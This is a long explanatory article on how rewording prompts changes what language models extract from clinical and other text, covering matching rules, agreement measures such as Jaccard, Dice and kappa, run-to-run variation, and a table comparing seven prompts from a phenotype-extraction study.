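# How prompt wording changes what language models extract from text

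## What a language model does when it extracts information

Information extraction converts free text into a list of items or a set of filled-in fields. For example, a hospital may want a list of every drug in its discharge letters, or a drug company may want the dose and route of administration from thousands of old study reports. Large language models now do much of this work because users can describe what they want in ordinary prose (the prompt) instead of writing rules or training a special-purpose program. But the same request can be worded in many ways, and different wordings can produce different results.

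One set of clinical examination notes includes the entry "ABDOMEN: Small umbilical hernia. Mild distention. Soft." If a prompt requests "phenotypes and clinical abnormalities", a model might return the hernia and the distention. If it requests only "phenotypes", which here means observable traits of the patient, the model might return the hernia alone. These outputs are invented, but the entry and the phrases come from *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* (Groza, Caufield and colleagues, 2024), which tested such prompts on two OpenAI models. In the preprint of the same paper (Groza, Caufield and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 returned 167 medical codes from 454 such entries for the longer phrase and 53 for the shorter. GPT-4's count barely changed (666 and 699). However, the prompt with the shorter phrase also told the model to leave the code blank where it found no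 direct match, and that instruction alone could have lowered the count.

### Forms of extraction

*Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses one sentence to show how the three classic forms of extraction differ: "In 1997, Steve Jobs returned as CEO of Apple." Entity recognition finds text that names something and gives it a type, so Steve Jobs is a person and Apple an organisation. Relation extraction connects entities, here as the triple (Steve Jobs, Work For, Apple). Event extraction finds the word that signals an event, "returned", and identifies who or what fills the event's roles, such as employee and employer.

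Medical extraction also has to match different wordings of the same concept, since "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" should become the same entry in a database. An ontology is a controlled vocabulary that gives every concept a code and a place in a hierarchy. The Human Phenotype Ontology, which Groza and colleagues used, has more than 16,500 terms. Concept recognition means finding the entities in a text and linking each to its code. In *UMCR*, Lamarche and Zouag (2026) define the task as taking a text, a target ontology and a guideline, and producing a list of pairs that each link a mention to an identifier. The definition includes a guideline because datasets differ on what counts as an item.

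When the fields are known in advance, the model fills in a schema, which sets out the fields and the values each may take. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) did this for 300,720 hospital discharge summaries. Its schema for the final diagnosis has just two lists, one for primary diagnoses and one for secondary. The schema for the physical examination has an entry for each organ system, with a status such as normal or abnormal and a list of abnormal findings. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) used 17 flags, each marked yes, no, or not documented. Changing the prompt can change only the values of flags like these, whereas in an open list, such as a list of diagnoses, it can also change the number of items.

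Many real tasks mix the forms. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026) extracted events from the social-history part of patient records, where a doctor might write "EtOH - a glass of wine 1-2x/month". From that note, the model should extract an alcohol event with a trigger word, status (current), amount, type and frequency.

### One call, step by step

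A call begins with the instruction. *Pub2FedIE* (2026), a project on clinical text, uses an entity prompt of a few lines to instruct the model to extract every explicitly stated entity of four listed types (problem, test, drug, treatment), copy the words exactly, number repeated strings, and return an empty list when nothing applies. A program then inserts the list of types and the document into marked slots, so the model receives one continuous text.

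In *Improving Large Language Models for Clinical Named Entity Recognition via Prompt Engineering*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built up a longer prompt in layers. They started with a task description and an output format, then added definitions from the guidelines that human annotators follow, then rules they wrote after looking at the model's mistakes, and finally worked examples.

The output format can affect how accurately a model extracts information. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained eight small open models to report the same entities in five formats. When the models copied out the sentence with brackets around each entity, they averaged about 92 out of 100 on F1, a score defined below. When they had to give the character positions where each entity starts and ends, the average fell to about 54, because the models are bad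 at counting characters.

Next comes generation. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, one after another. Xu and colleagues write the probability of a whole output Y, given the document X and the prompt P, as a product:

p(Y | X, P) = p(y₁ | X, P) × p(y₂ | X, P, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, P, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text used for the next step. Every step depends on the prompt, so changing a word in it can in principle alter any token of the answer. Each step also depends on the earlier output, so an item the model has written or skipped affects what comes after it. The procedure does not require the model to list all the candidates before judging each one. Groza and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both set the temperature, which controls randomness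 in the choice of tokens, to zero. This reduces the variation between runs but does not eliminate it.

Models produce codes the same way. Unless someone supplies a lookup tool, the model composes an identifier digit by digit, and the result may not belong to any concept. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models for codes from SNOMED CT, a very large clinical vocabulary, and found that between 11 and 19 percent of the codes did not exist. When the models chose from five retrieved candidates instead, the share dropped to almost zero. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used its software to re-annotate the test data, which biases their accuracy comparisons. Whether a code exists, though, can be checked against the official release. Groza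 and colleagues found a much lower rate in the preprint, where non-existent codes made up at most about one percent of the output.

A program then has to parse the model's answer. Schwethelm and colleagues used their schema to restrict what the model could generate, checked the result against further rules (an organ system with status "normal" may not list abnormal findings) and made the model try again when a check failed. Murin excluded records that failed validation. Dogan and colleagues repaired wrong character positions and deleted events that lacked a required field. The evaluated output therefore depends on both the model and the code that checks and repairs its answers, and one prompt may look worse than another only because its output fails to parse more often. A record that passes every check can still contain the wrong diagnosis.

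The last step is comparison with the gold standard, the human-made annotations of the same document.

### Correct, incorrect and missed items

An item the model returns is correct if it is in the gold standard and incorrect if it is not. An item in the gold standard that the model does not return is missed. For open lists, Schwethelm and colleagues reject a count of items the model rightly left out as meaningless, because there is no end to the things a document does not mention. In a schema, however, a field can be rightly empty. *From archive to resource* (2026), on data from old study reports, gives a field with no information in the document the reference value "Not Available" and counts any information the model returns for it as an error.

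Three scores summarise the counts. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, or correct / (correct + incorrect). Recall is the share of gold items that the model found, or correct / (correct + missed). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low. If the gold standard for a document has ten items and the model returns eight, six of them correct, then precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.90/1.35, or 0.67.

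F1 depends on how many items are correct, wrong or missed, not on which items they are. If the ten gold items are numbered 1 to 10, prompt A might return items 1 to 6 and two wrong ones, while prompt B returns items 5 to 10 and two different wrong ones. Both have an F1 of 0.67, but they share only items 5 and 6 of the fourteen distinct items returned. Switching from A to B would leave the score unchanged but replace three quarters of the list.

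High recall limits how much the correct items found by two prompts can differ. If there are ten correct items to find, two prompts that each find nine must share at least eight. Errors have no such limit, so two prompts with excellent scores may have none in common. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 0.16 on 228 research abstracts with each of two other prompts, but it returned 7,780 codes with one and 6,698 with the other. Measures of agreement are designed to detect differences between outputs that equal F1 scores don't show.

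The counts also depend on what the evaluator accepts as a match. Hu and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 output, produced with their basic prompt on synthetic discharge summaries, in two ways. The F1 was 0.51 when an entity had to match the gold boundaries exactly and 0.80 when an overlap was enough. Groza and colleagues ignored position, and their document-level score counted a code as found if the model returned it at least once for the document. *From archive to resource* has a middle grade, "Partially Correct", for answers such as "Oral" where the reference value is "Oral Gavage".

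An extraction can be incorrect in several ways. Doctors who checked the extractions in Schwethelm and colleagues' study made 13,744 item-level decisions and recorded 231 omissions, 157 wrong attributes (such as a wrong dose or category), 42 changes of clinical meaning and only 14 fabrications. They reviewed the extractions side by side with the source instead of annotating it from scratch, which may have made omissions easier to overlook, so the true number may be higher.

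The gold standard can also be wrong. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) reports that several apparent model errors turned out to be omissions or wrong labels by the annotators. Dogan and colleagues print a worked example, drawn from the training data, in which the patient lives alone but the annotation reads "with_others". The mistake may be in the data or only in the printing, but a model that answered "alone" would be marked wrong under that annotation.

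### Rewording a task and redefining it

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, distinguishes prompt sensitivity, where behaviour changes although the new wording describes an equivalent task, from specification fragility, where the task description was vague or incomplete to begin with. This distinction is hard to apply without a way to judge whether two tasks are equivalent. A workable test is to imagine giving each instruction, with no other guidance, to a careful human annotator. The tasks are equivalent if the annotator would mark the same items both times; otherwise, the new wording has changed the task.

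Replacing "extract" with "identify" clearly changes only a prompt's wording, but using a broader noun may also change what the prompt asks for. Groza and colleagues call the prompt with "phenotypes" a variation of the one with "phenotypes and clinical abnormalities", but in their preprint they also describe it as conceptually targeting a subset. Both descriptions are defensible, because "phenotypes and clinical abnormalities" sounds broader, but the permitted answers to both prompts are codes from the same ontology of phenotypic abnormalities.

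Changing the output format sometimes changes only the notation and sometimes changes what counts as a correct answer. Zhan and colleagues saw almost no difference between square brackets and XML tags, which carry the same information. Their format that groups entities by category omits positions, so a correct answer no longer distinguishes two mentions of the same protein.

Definitions are the hardest case, because adding one may change the task or only state it more accurately. Hu and colleagues' rule that "Consultation procedures should not be annotated as tests" narrows the ordinary meaning of "test", but it also brings the prompt closer to the definition used in the gold standard. Lamarche and Zouag compared a single phrase describing the wanted entities with a structured summary of each dataset's guideline. F1 was 4 points higher with the summary, on average over four datasets, though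 the structured version also changed the instructions for linking and filtering. A paraphrase can also change the task by leaving something out. When Dogan and colleagues replaced the full annotation guidelines with a summary written by a language model, recall was the lowest of the methods they compared, on a sample of only 30 notes. The summary had omitted, among other things, that annotators treat "status" differently for employment than for every other category.

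Some apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from prompts that don't fully specify the task. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) makes the related point that a prompt influences which task the model infers. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that gave clear instructions and named the answer options. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percent across the bare prompts and by 2 to 3 percent across the explicit ones. Vagueness explains much of the variation but not all of it, since the explicit prompts did worse or varied more on some text-classification sets. The study also used small open models that picked one label at a time, which is a simpler job than extraction.

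To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter has to change the phrasing while keeping the schema and its definitions fixed. Murin's three prompts come close. They all use the same fields and permitted values, but one describes the task in continuous prose, one has the model quote its evidence before answering, and one puts each field as a separate question. Quoting evidence first adds a step to the task, though, so it is debatable whether that prompt differs only in wording.

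## How to measure agreement between two prompts

Suppose a hospital runs two prompts over the same discharge letters with the same model. To measure how well the outputs agree, the hospital first needs a rule for when two items count as the same. It then needs a measure that suits the output, because a free list of diagnoses and a set of yes/no fields need different measures. It also needs to know how much the output changes when the prompt stays the same, because some of the difference between the two outputs would have appeared anyway.

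### When two items count as the same

If one prompt returns "mild distention" and the other returns "distention", a program that compares exact text finds no match. A program that accepts overlapping text finds one, and so does a program that compares ontology codes, if both phrases map to the same code.

Exact matching distorts the comparison of errors most. If the gold standard has "distention of the abdomen" and the two prompts return two other wordings of the same finding, exact matching counts one incorrect item and one missed item for each prompt, and the incorrect items differ. An evaluator would conclude that the prompts make different mistakes, although a doctor reading the note would say that both found the right thing.

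Exact matching can often reject valid extractions. Lamarche and Langlais (2024), in *BenchIEFL*, examined a benchmark for open information extraction, in which a system turns sentences into short statements without a fixed list of relations. The benchmark accepted only exact matches, and its makers had tried to list every acceptable phrasing of each fact. Even so, in 26 of 50 sentences, exact matching rejected a valid statement from at least one of four systems. Lamarche and Langlais then marked by hand which outputs of seven systems should match which facts, and tested several matching rules against those marks. Exact matching reached an F1 of 0.83. The score rose to 0.96 when the rule also split combined statements such as "He is Canadian and a musician" and accepted some statements that had the same words but divided them differently between subject, relation and object. Ignoring punctuation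 and capitals added another 0.01. They designed these rules after looking at the same 50 sentences, so the gain on new text may be smaller.

Loose matching rules can create false agreement. A rule that accepts any shared word would match "stroke" with "family history of stroke", though they describe different people. Counting is also ambiguous when items overlap. If prompt A returns "nausea and vomiting" as one item and prompt B returns "nausea" and "vomiting" separately, the lists share one item counting from A's list and two counting from B's. A simple fix is to split combined items first, then pair each item with at most one item in the other list.

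How much difference to tolerate between two items depends on their length. *A systematic workflow for utilizing and evaluating large language models* (Wenderoth, von Philipsborn and colleagues, 2026) compared quotes that GPT-5 and a human expert had taken from German news articles about a tax on animal-based foods. It treated two quotes as equivalent if their texts were more than 70 percent alike, if one contained the other, or if they shared a sentence. This rule is reasonable for quotes of a sentence or two, but it would count the two strokes above as one.

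Comparing codes avoids most problems with phrasing, but a general code and a more specific one below it still count as different. An invented or mistaken code can also hide that both prompts found the same passage.

Measured agreement can depend on how the scoring program parses answers. Du (2026), in *Forensic Paired Auditing of Multi-Hop Retrieval with Pair-ID*, had two models answer questions from retrieved passages, then recorded which of three edits to the passages led each model to a correct answer. The two models' records agreed in 56.4 percent of comparisons. Agreement rose to 60.3 percent when the program scored the same answers but first picked out a leading "yes" or "no" from longer ones. The study tested question answering rather than extraction, but any pipeline that parses free text can have the same problem.

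It is safest to choose the matching rule before looking at the results, use it to compare the prompts' outputs with each other and with the gold standard, and also report agreement under a stricter or looser rule. If agreement rises sharply under the looser rule, the outputs differ mostly in how the items are phrased.

### Overlap measures for free lists

Suppose a gold standard lists six current diagnoses for a patient: hypertension, diabetes, asthma, gout, migraine and anaemia. Prompt A returns the first five plus three wrong items: a stroke that the patient's father had, a pneumonia that the doctors ruled out, and a penicillin allergy. Prompt B returns the first four plus one wrong item, chest pain, which the annotation guideline treats as a symptom. Neither returns anaemia, so nine of the ten distinct items appear in at least one output. The F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.71 for A and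 0.73 for B.

Directional overlap is the share of one prompt's items that the other also returned. The prompts share four items, so the overlap is 4/8 = 0.50 with A as the base and 4/5 = 0.80 with B as the base. A report that gives only one of these figures should name the base. The Jaccard index divides the shared items by all distinct items returned, 4/9 = 0.44. The Dice coefficient divides twice the shared items by the sum of the two list lengths, (2 × 4)/(8 + 5) = 0.62. The overlap coefficient divides the shared items by the length of the shorter list, 4/5 = 0.80.

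Dice is the same measure as the F1 score. If you treat B's list as the gold standard, A's precision is shared/A and its recall is shared/B, and the F1 formula turns these into 2 × shared/(A + B). Swapping the two prompts swaps precision and recall but leaves the score unchanged. *RLIMS-P*, a paper on a text-mining tool for protein research, used this property to compare two human curators on 34 abstracts without deciding which was right. The formula dates from the 1940s. Dice and Sørensen introduced it independently in ecology, according to *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*.

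Jaccard and Dice contain the same information, because Jaccard = Dice/(2 − Dice). But Dice is higher for a given pair of lists unless the lists are identical or share nothing, so a Dice of 0.62 in one study and a Jaccard of 0.44 in another may describe the same amount of agreement.

None of these figures for the whole list shows whether the prompts agree on what they get right or on what they get wrong. That requires separate calculations for correct, incorrect and missed items:

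| Measure | All returned items | Correct | Incorrect | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional overlap, base A | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0/3 = 0 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Directional overlap, base B | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | 4/9 = 0.44 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0/4 = 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Dice coefficient | 8/13 = 0.62 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0/4 = 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Overlap coefficient | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

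The overall Jaccard index of 0.44 combines strong agreement on correct items with no agreement on errors. The columns for correct and missed items are not independent evidence, because the only difference in both is migraine, which A found and B missed. Migraine lowers the Jaccard index more among missed items only because there are fewer of them.

High overlap among correct items is also partly due to high recall, since two prompts that each find most of the correct items must share many of them. If A and B had independently picked five and four of the six correct items, they would share 5 × 4/6, or about 3.3, on average, only slightly fewer than the four they actually share. A gap between the "correct" and "incorrect" columns therefore does not by itself prove that the prompts fail for different reasons.

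### Shorter lists and different lists

A low Jaccard index can mean that one list is short or that the two lists contain different things. Suppose one prompt returns ten items and the other returns five of those ten. The Jaccard index is 0.50 (5/10). If each prompt instead returns nine items and they share six, the index is again 0.50 (6/12). But the overlap coefficient is 1.00 (5/5) for the first pair and 0.67 (6/9) for the second. Switching from the five-item list to the ten-item list adds five items, some of which may be wrong, and removes none. Switching between the two nine-item lists adds three items and removes three others.

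The list lengths also limit the Jaccard index, which cannot exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. In the preprint by Groza and colleagues, GPT-3.5 returned lists of 167 and 53 codes, so the index could not have been higher than 0.32.

The overlap coefficient has the opposite weakness. A prompt that returns only "hypertension" gets a perfect 1.00 against any list that includes hypertension. Reporting the number of shared items and the number unique to each prompt is therefore best, because a reader can calculate every measure from those three counts. In the diagnoses example, 4 items are shared, 4 are unique to one prompt and 1 is unique to the other.

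### From one document to many

With many documents, an evaluator can average the per-document scores or add up the counts across documents and compute a single score. Suppose two prompts each return the same single item for one note and share two of ten distinct items for another. The average Jaccard index is (1.00 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60, but the pooled index is 3/11 = 0.27. Averaging gives each document equal weight, while pooling gives more weight to documents with long lists.

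Documents where both lists are empty also need a rule, because the Jaccard index becomes 0/0. Murin counts two empty lists as full agreement, which makes sense for whole outputs, since both prompts found nothing to report. For errors, this rule can be badly misleading. If neither prompt makes an error in 90 of 100 notes, and their errors in the other ten never coincide, the average error overlap is 0.90 even though the prompts share no errors. Pooling the counts gives the correct overlap of zero.

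### Cohen's kappa for fixed fields

When a schema has a fixed set of values, two prompts can also agree by chance. Suppose they fill in a yes/no field for N notes. Let a be the number of notes where both give "yes", b where only prompt A does, c where only prompt B does, and d where both give "no". The observed agreement is Ao = (a + d)/N.

To estimate the agreement expected by chance, let p be the share of notes for which A gives "yes" and q the share for which B does. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, both would be "yes" in a share pq of the notes and both "no" in a share (1 − p)(1 − q). Chance agreement, Ae, is the sum of those two terms. The prompts can therefore exceed chance by at most 1 − Ae, and kappa is the portion of that margin they achieve:

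κ = (Ao − Ae)/(1 − Ae)

GATE's *IAA Measures for Classification Tasks*, a page in a text-processing toolkit's manual, gives the same formula. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For a field with three values, Ae has one product for each value. Murin treats "yes", "no" and "not documented" as unordered, because "not documented" is not halfway between "yes" and "no".

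Chance correction matters in clinical schemas because one value often dominates. Suppose two prompts agree on 90 of 100 notes, and each gives "yes" for 50 of the 100. Then Ae, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If they still agree on 90 notes but each gives "yes" for only seven of the 100, with two of those in common, Ae rises to 0.87 and kappa falls to 0.23.

Kappa is low here, at 0.23, partly because the prompts mostly disagree about which patients should get a "yes". But it is also unstable. If one of the ten disagreements became a joint "yes", kappa would rise to 0.35, whereas the same change in the balanced field would raise it only from 0.80 to 0.82. Murin therefore left out of the summary any field with fewer than ten "yes" answers across all the prompts.

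GATE recommends reporting agreement on each value alongside kappa. Agreement on "yes" is 2a/(2a + b + c), and agreement on "no" is 2d/(2d + b + c). In the rare-value example these are 0.29 and 0.95, which shows more clearly than kappa that the problem is low agreement on "yes". GATE also warns that Cohen's kappa is affected when one annotator uses a value much more often than the other. An alternative version of kappa estimates chance agreement from the two annotators' combined answers, and for most data the two versions give similar values.

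### Why kappa does not work for free lists

The calculation requires d, the number of cases that both prompts rejected, but a free list has no such number. GATE gives the example of named entities. If one annotator marks a name and another does not, the name is a "non-entity" for the second annotator, but nobody can count the other non-entities in a text because it is unclear how many words each should have.

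Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that this matters less than one might expect. For a yes/no decision, the kappa formula can be rewritten as

κ = 2(ad − bc)/[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

Kappa approaches the Dice coefficient as d, the number of possible items that neither prompt returned, grows. When d is very large, the terms without d become negligible, and dividing the numerator and denominator by d leaves 2a/(2a + b + c). This is the Dice coefficient, where a is the number of items both prompts returned and b and c are the numbers unique to each prompt. It is also the agreement on "yes" from the previous section.

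Kappa can rise when there are more items that neither rater marks, even if the items they do mark stay the same. In an example from *F-measure* (Evans, 2025), both raters mark 227 items, only the first marks 31, only the second marks 50, and neither marks 192. Kappa is 0.675 and Dice is 0.849. Raising the last count to 2,000 would increase kappa to 0.83 and leave Dice unchanged.

Ontology codes come from a finite vocabulary, so an evaluator could count the negatives and compute kappa, but the result would be almost the same as Dice. If the nine returned items in the diagnosis example were codes from a vocabulary of 16,500, kappa and Dice would both be 0.615. Dice or the Jaccard index is the sensible choice for free lists, and kappa for fixed fields.

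### Separating wording from run-to-run variation

A model may return a different list each time it runs the same prompt. Wenderoth and colleagues saw the number of results vary by about 3 percent either way between identical runs, and F1 by about 1.5 percentage points. Those figures describe totals, so the lists themselves could have changed more. They ran each configuration three times and reported the run with the median F1.

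Even at temperature zero, when the software picks the most probable token at each step, the probabilities can shift slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. A server that processes many users' requests together may add in a different order depending on how many arrive at once. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can put the other one ahead, and the model then continues from a different token. The output can also change if the provider sends requests to different machines or updates a model without changing its name.

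An evaluator can account for variation between runs by running prompts A and B twice each on every document. They compare each prompt's outputs with those from its own repeat, and average the two results to get the repeat agreement. They then measure the agreement between A's outputs and B's, and subtract the repeat agreement from it. A negative result means that changing the prompt reduces agreement by more than running the same prompt again does. Alternating the prompts keeps an unannounced model update from affecting only one of them.

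Both prompts need repeated runs, as an example shows. Suppose that A includes a particular item in 60 percent of runs and B includes it in 90 percent. Two runs of A agree about the item (both include it or both leave it out) with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two runs of B agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, for an average of 0.67. One run of A and one of B agree with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Subtracting the average from this gives −0.09, which is −(0.9 − 0.6)². In general, for an item with inclusion probabilities p and q, the expected difference is −(p − q)², so it is zero only if both prompts include the item equally often. If the evaluator had repeated only prompt A, the difference would have been 0.58 − 0.52 = +0.06, which would wrongly suggest that rewording made the model more consistent.

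For whole lists the same subtraction works with Dice or the Jaccard index, although the simple formula no longer applies.

### JudgeSense

The most thorough use of this design is in a related field. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested models as judges, which grade text by choosing from a few labels instead of extracting information from it. It covers 25 models and 880 test cases in four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses.

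Each model received each case four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. One pair of instructions asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", followed in both cases by a request for YES or NO. The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer, and the main result is a difference:

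ΔJSS = JSS(reworded) − JSS(repeated)

On average, rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing a response and 3.4 on choosing a passage. The researchers had set 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. Only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that after they accounted for models from the same company tending to behave alike.

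Much of the loss on coherence came from the number of possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. For the same reason, an extraction field with many permitted values may look more sensitive to wording than a yes/no field.

The study also shows how subtraction can mislead. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating only 63.0 percent of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly, and 62.8 percent of the time when it was reworded. The difference of almost zero makes the model seem immune to rewording, but more than a third of its ratings changed even when the prompt did not. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report but do not interpret results with a repeat agreement below 0.90, which excluded 11 of the 98 combinations of model and task. They chose this cut-off after a pilot in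 which a wrong setting had hidden the effect. It raises the headline figure for average loss on coherence from 15.8 points to 18.1.

The researchers count an answer that the program could not read as a disagreement, because the model did complete a response. They exclude refusals, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly consistent. These rules can determine the result. In the passage task, 32.7 percent of Claude Sonnet's answers were unreadable with one set of wordings and 12.2 percent with the other, so the researchers say formatting accounts for much of the model's apparent sensitivity. In extraction, the equivalent problem is output that fails validation. Murin excludes such records, which may make prompts look more alike than they are in use. The clearest solution is to report agreement both with and without them.

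Results from one setup may not hold in another. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku through an agent program instead of calling it directly, repeat agreement on coherence dropped from 0.998 to 0.684, and the measured loss of agreement from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The model was less consistent in every respect, but a reader who saw only the smaller loss would think it had improved. A team should measure agreement in the software it will use, and always report repeat agreement alongside the loss from rewording.

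The study is weakened by the lack of an independent check on whether the paired instructions require the same judgement. Its checks covered form, such as whether both instructions allow the same answers. The study's design also applies to extraction, but its percentages do not, because a judge picks one label while an extractor may write dozens of items, each depending on the earlier ones.

### Repeats, prompts and models in one extraction task

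*All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated* (Cohen, Yu and McDougal, 2026) reports comparable figures for a task much closer to extraction. Models read 5,133 code files from a neuroscience repository and gave each file one of 19 labels for the type of ion channel or receptor it simulates. A second run of GPT-5.2 with the same prompt gave about 4.6 percent of the files a different label (a kappa of 0.95). Labels differed for 8 to 9 percent of files between two prompts on the same model, and for 11.4 to 13.6 percent between GPT-5.2 and a smaller model.

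Roughly half of the disagreement between the prompts would probably have occurred without any change of prompt. The remaining 4 percentage points or so are not purely an effect of wording, because the second prompt added guidelines based on the human annotation. The labels changed much more than the accuracy did. The guidelines raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 86.2 to 88.1 percent on 253 test files, a net gain of about five files. Across the full collection, 8 to 9 percent of files changed label, which is more than 400 files.

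Cohen and colleagues also compared agreement with the human annotators' confidence. Agreement between repeated runs of GPT-5.2 was 95.3 percent on high-confidence files and 94.4 percent on the others. Agreement between the smaller model's outputs with and without the guidelines was 91.0 percent on high-confidence files and 81.9 percent on the rest. Changing the prompt may therefore matter most where people also find the answer unclear, while run-to-run variation is spread more evenly. The evidence for this contrast is weak at best, because the two comparisons used different models.

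### Scores that need many rephrasings

Comparing two prompts gives no idea of how a typical rewording would behave. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, take a broader approach for classification tasks. They run about 30 rephrasings of an instruction and look at the distribution of labels each text receives. If p(c) is the share of rephrasings that give label c, and there are C possible labels, the sensitivity for that text is

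S = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)/ln C

The score S is 0 when every rephrasing gives the same label and 1 when the labels are spread evenly across all the available options. If six labels are available, and 24 of 30 rephrasings give one label while the other six give another, S is 0.28. Calculating S does not require a gold standard.

The second score, consistency, requires knowing each text's correct class. It compares two texts from the same class and equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between their label distributions across prompt rephrasings. If one text gets two labels in shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gets the same labels in shares of 0.5 and 0.5, consistency is 0.70. High consistency together with high sensitivity suggests that the rephrasings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, which a better prompt might fix.

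In one test with the model Llama 3, the ten most sensitive questions were all about dates, such as "When did Hawaii become a state?" Errica and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt explaining that dates belong to the class "Number". Average sensitivity on those questions fell from 0.61 to 0.21, and the share of correct labels rose from 51 to 86 percent. They tested the sentence on the same ten questions that had led them to add it, so the result is not evidence of a general improvement.

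With only two prompts, these scores add nothing. A text gets either one label or two equally common ones, so sensitivity has only two possible values, which show whether the prompts agree. Murin preferred kappa for this reason, having three prompts to compare. Sensitivity also includes run-to-run variation unless someone measures that separately. Neither score applies to free lists, which have no fixed number of labels.

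### How much the result depends on the documents

An agreement figure from a sample of documents needs a confidence interval. Items from the same document shouldn't be treated as independent when calculating it, though they often are, because the outputs from two prompts tend to agree or disagree on many of those items together. For example, if the model interprets a heading such as "Past history" differently under each prompt, the outputs may disagree on all ten diagnoses below it.

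Resampling whole documents gives a confidence interval for the agreement between two prompts. From a collection of 100 notes, a program draws 100 at random with replacement, so some notes appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn note keeps all its items and all the outputs from both prompts, including repeated runs. The program then recalculates the agreement between the prompts and the difference between that and the agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results for each measure form its interval. If some patients have several notes, the program should draw patients instead of notes.

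The more strongly the items in a document are correlated, the wider the confidence interval should be. With m items per document and a correlation of r between them, the variance of an average grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)r. For 20 items and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked for a similar problem because their 250 passage comparisons came from only 50 topics. Resampling the source records instead of the individual cases widened no pooled interval by more than 0.002. The effect may be larger for extraction from long documents, and the check requires no additional model calls.

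Overlap among errors usually has the widest interval, because accurate prompts make few errors. If two prompts make five errors each, their error Jaccard index is 1/9 = 0.11 when they share one error and 2/8 = 0.25 when they share two. More documents would narrow the interval, but they would not show how a third wording would behave, because resampling documents leaves the prompts fixed.

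## How far seven prompts agreed in a study of phenotype extraction

Groza and colleagues ran seven prompts on two models and measured how often the prompts agreed on correct codes and on incorrect ones. The models are now old, but the paper reports the overlap for every pair of prompts, so readers can estimate how much of the disagreement came from the wording, how much from the length of the lists, and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

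### The prompts and their scores

The first corpus has 228 research abstracts with 2,773 annotated mentions of 497 distinct codes. The second has 454 short entries from physical examinations of children with genetic conditions, averaging 56 characters, with 783 mentions of 358 codes. The models were GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-16k) and GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview). The researchers chose simple prompts that need little skill to write.

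The table gives each prompt's document-level F1 score, which counts a code once per document.

| Prompt | Key wording or method | Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | Abstracts, GPT-4 | Examinations, GPT-3.5 | Examinations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "extract phenotypes and clinical abnormalities", then align them to codes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 2 | "extract phenotypes", then align them; leave the code blank if there is no direct match | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
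| 3 | "extract Human Phenotype Ontology terms", with their positions | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 4 | "perform automated concept recognition" | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 5 | Prompt 1's noun phrase, but extraction and coding in separate calls | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 6 | Prompt 2's noun, but extraction and coding in separate calls | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 7 | A list of terms with their codes, then find those terms in the text | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

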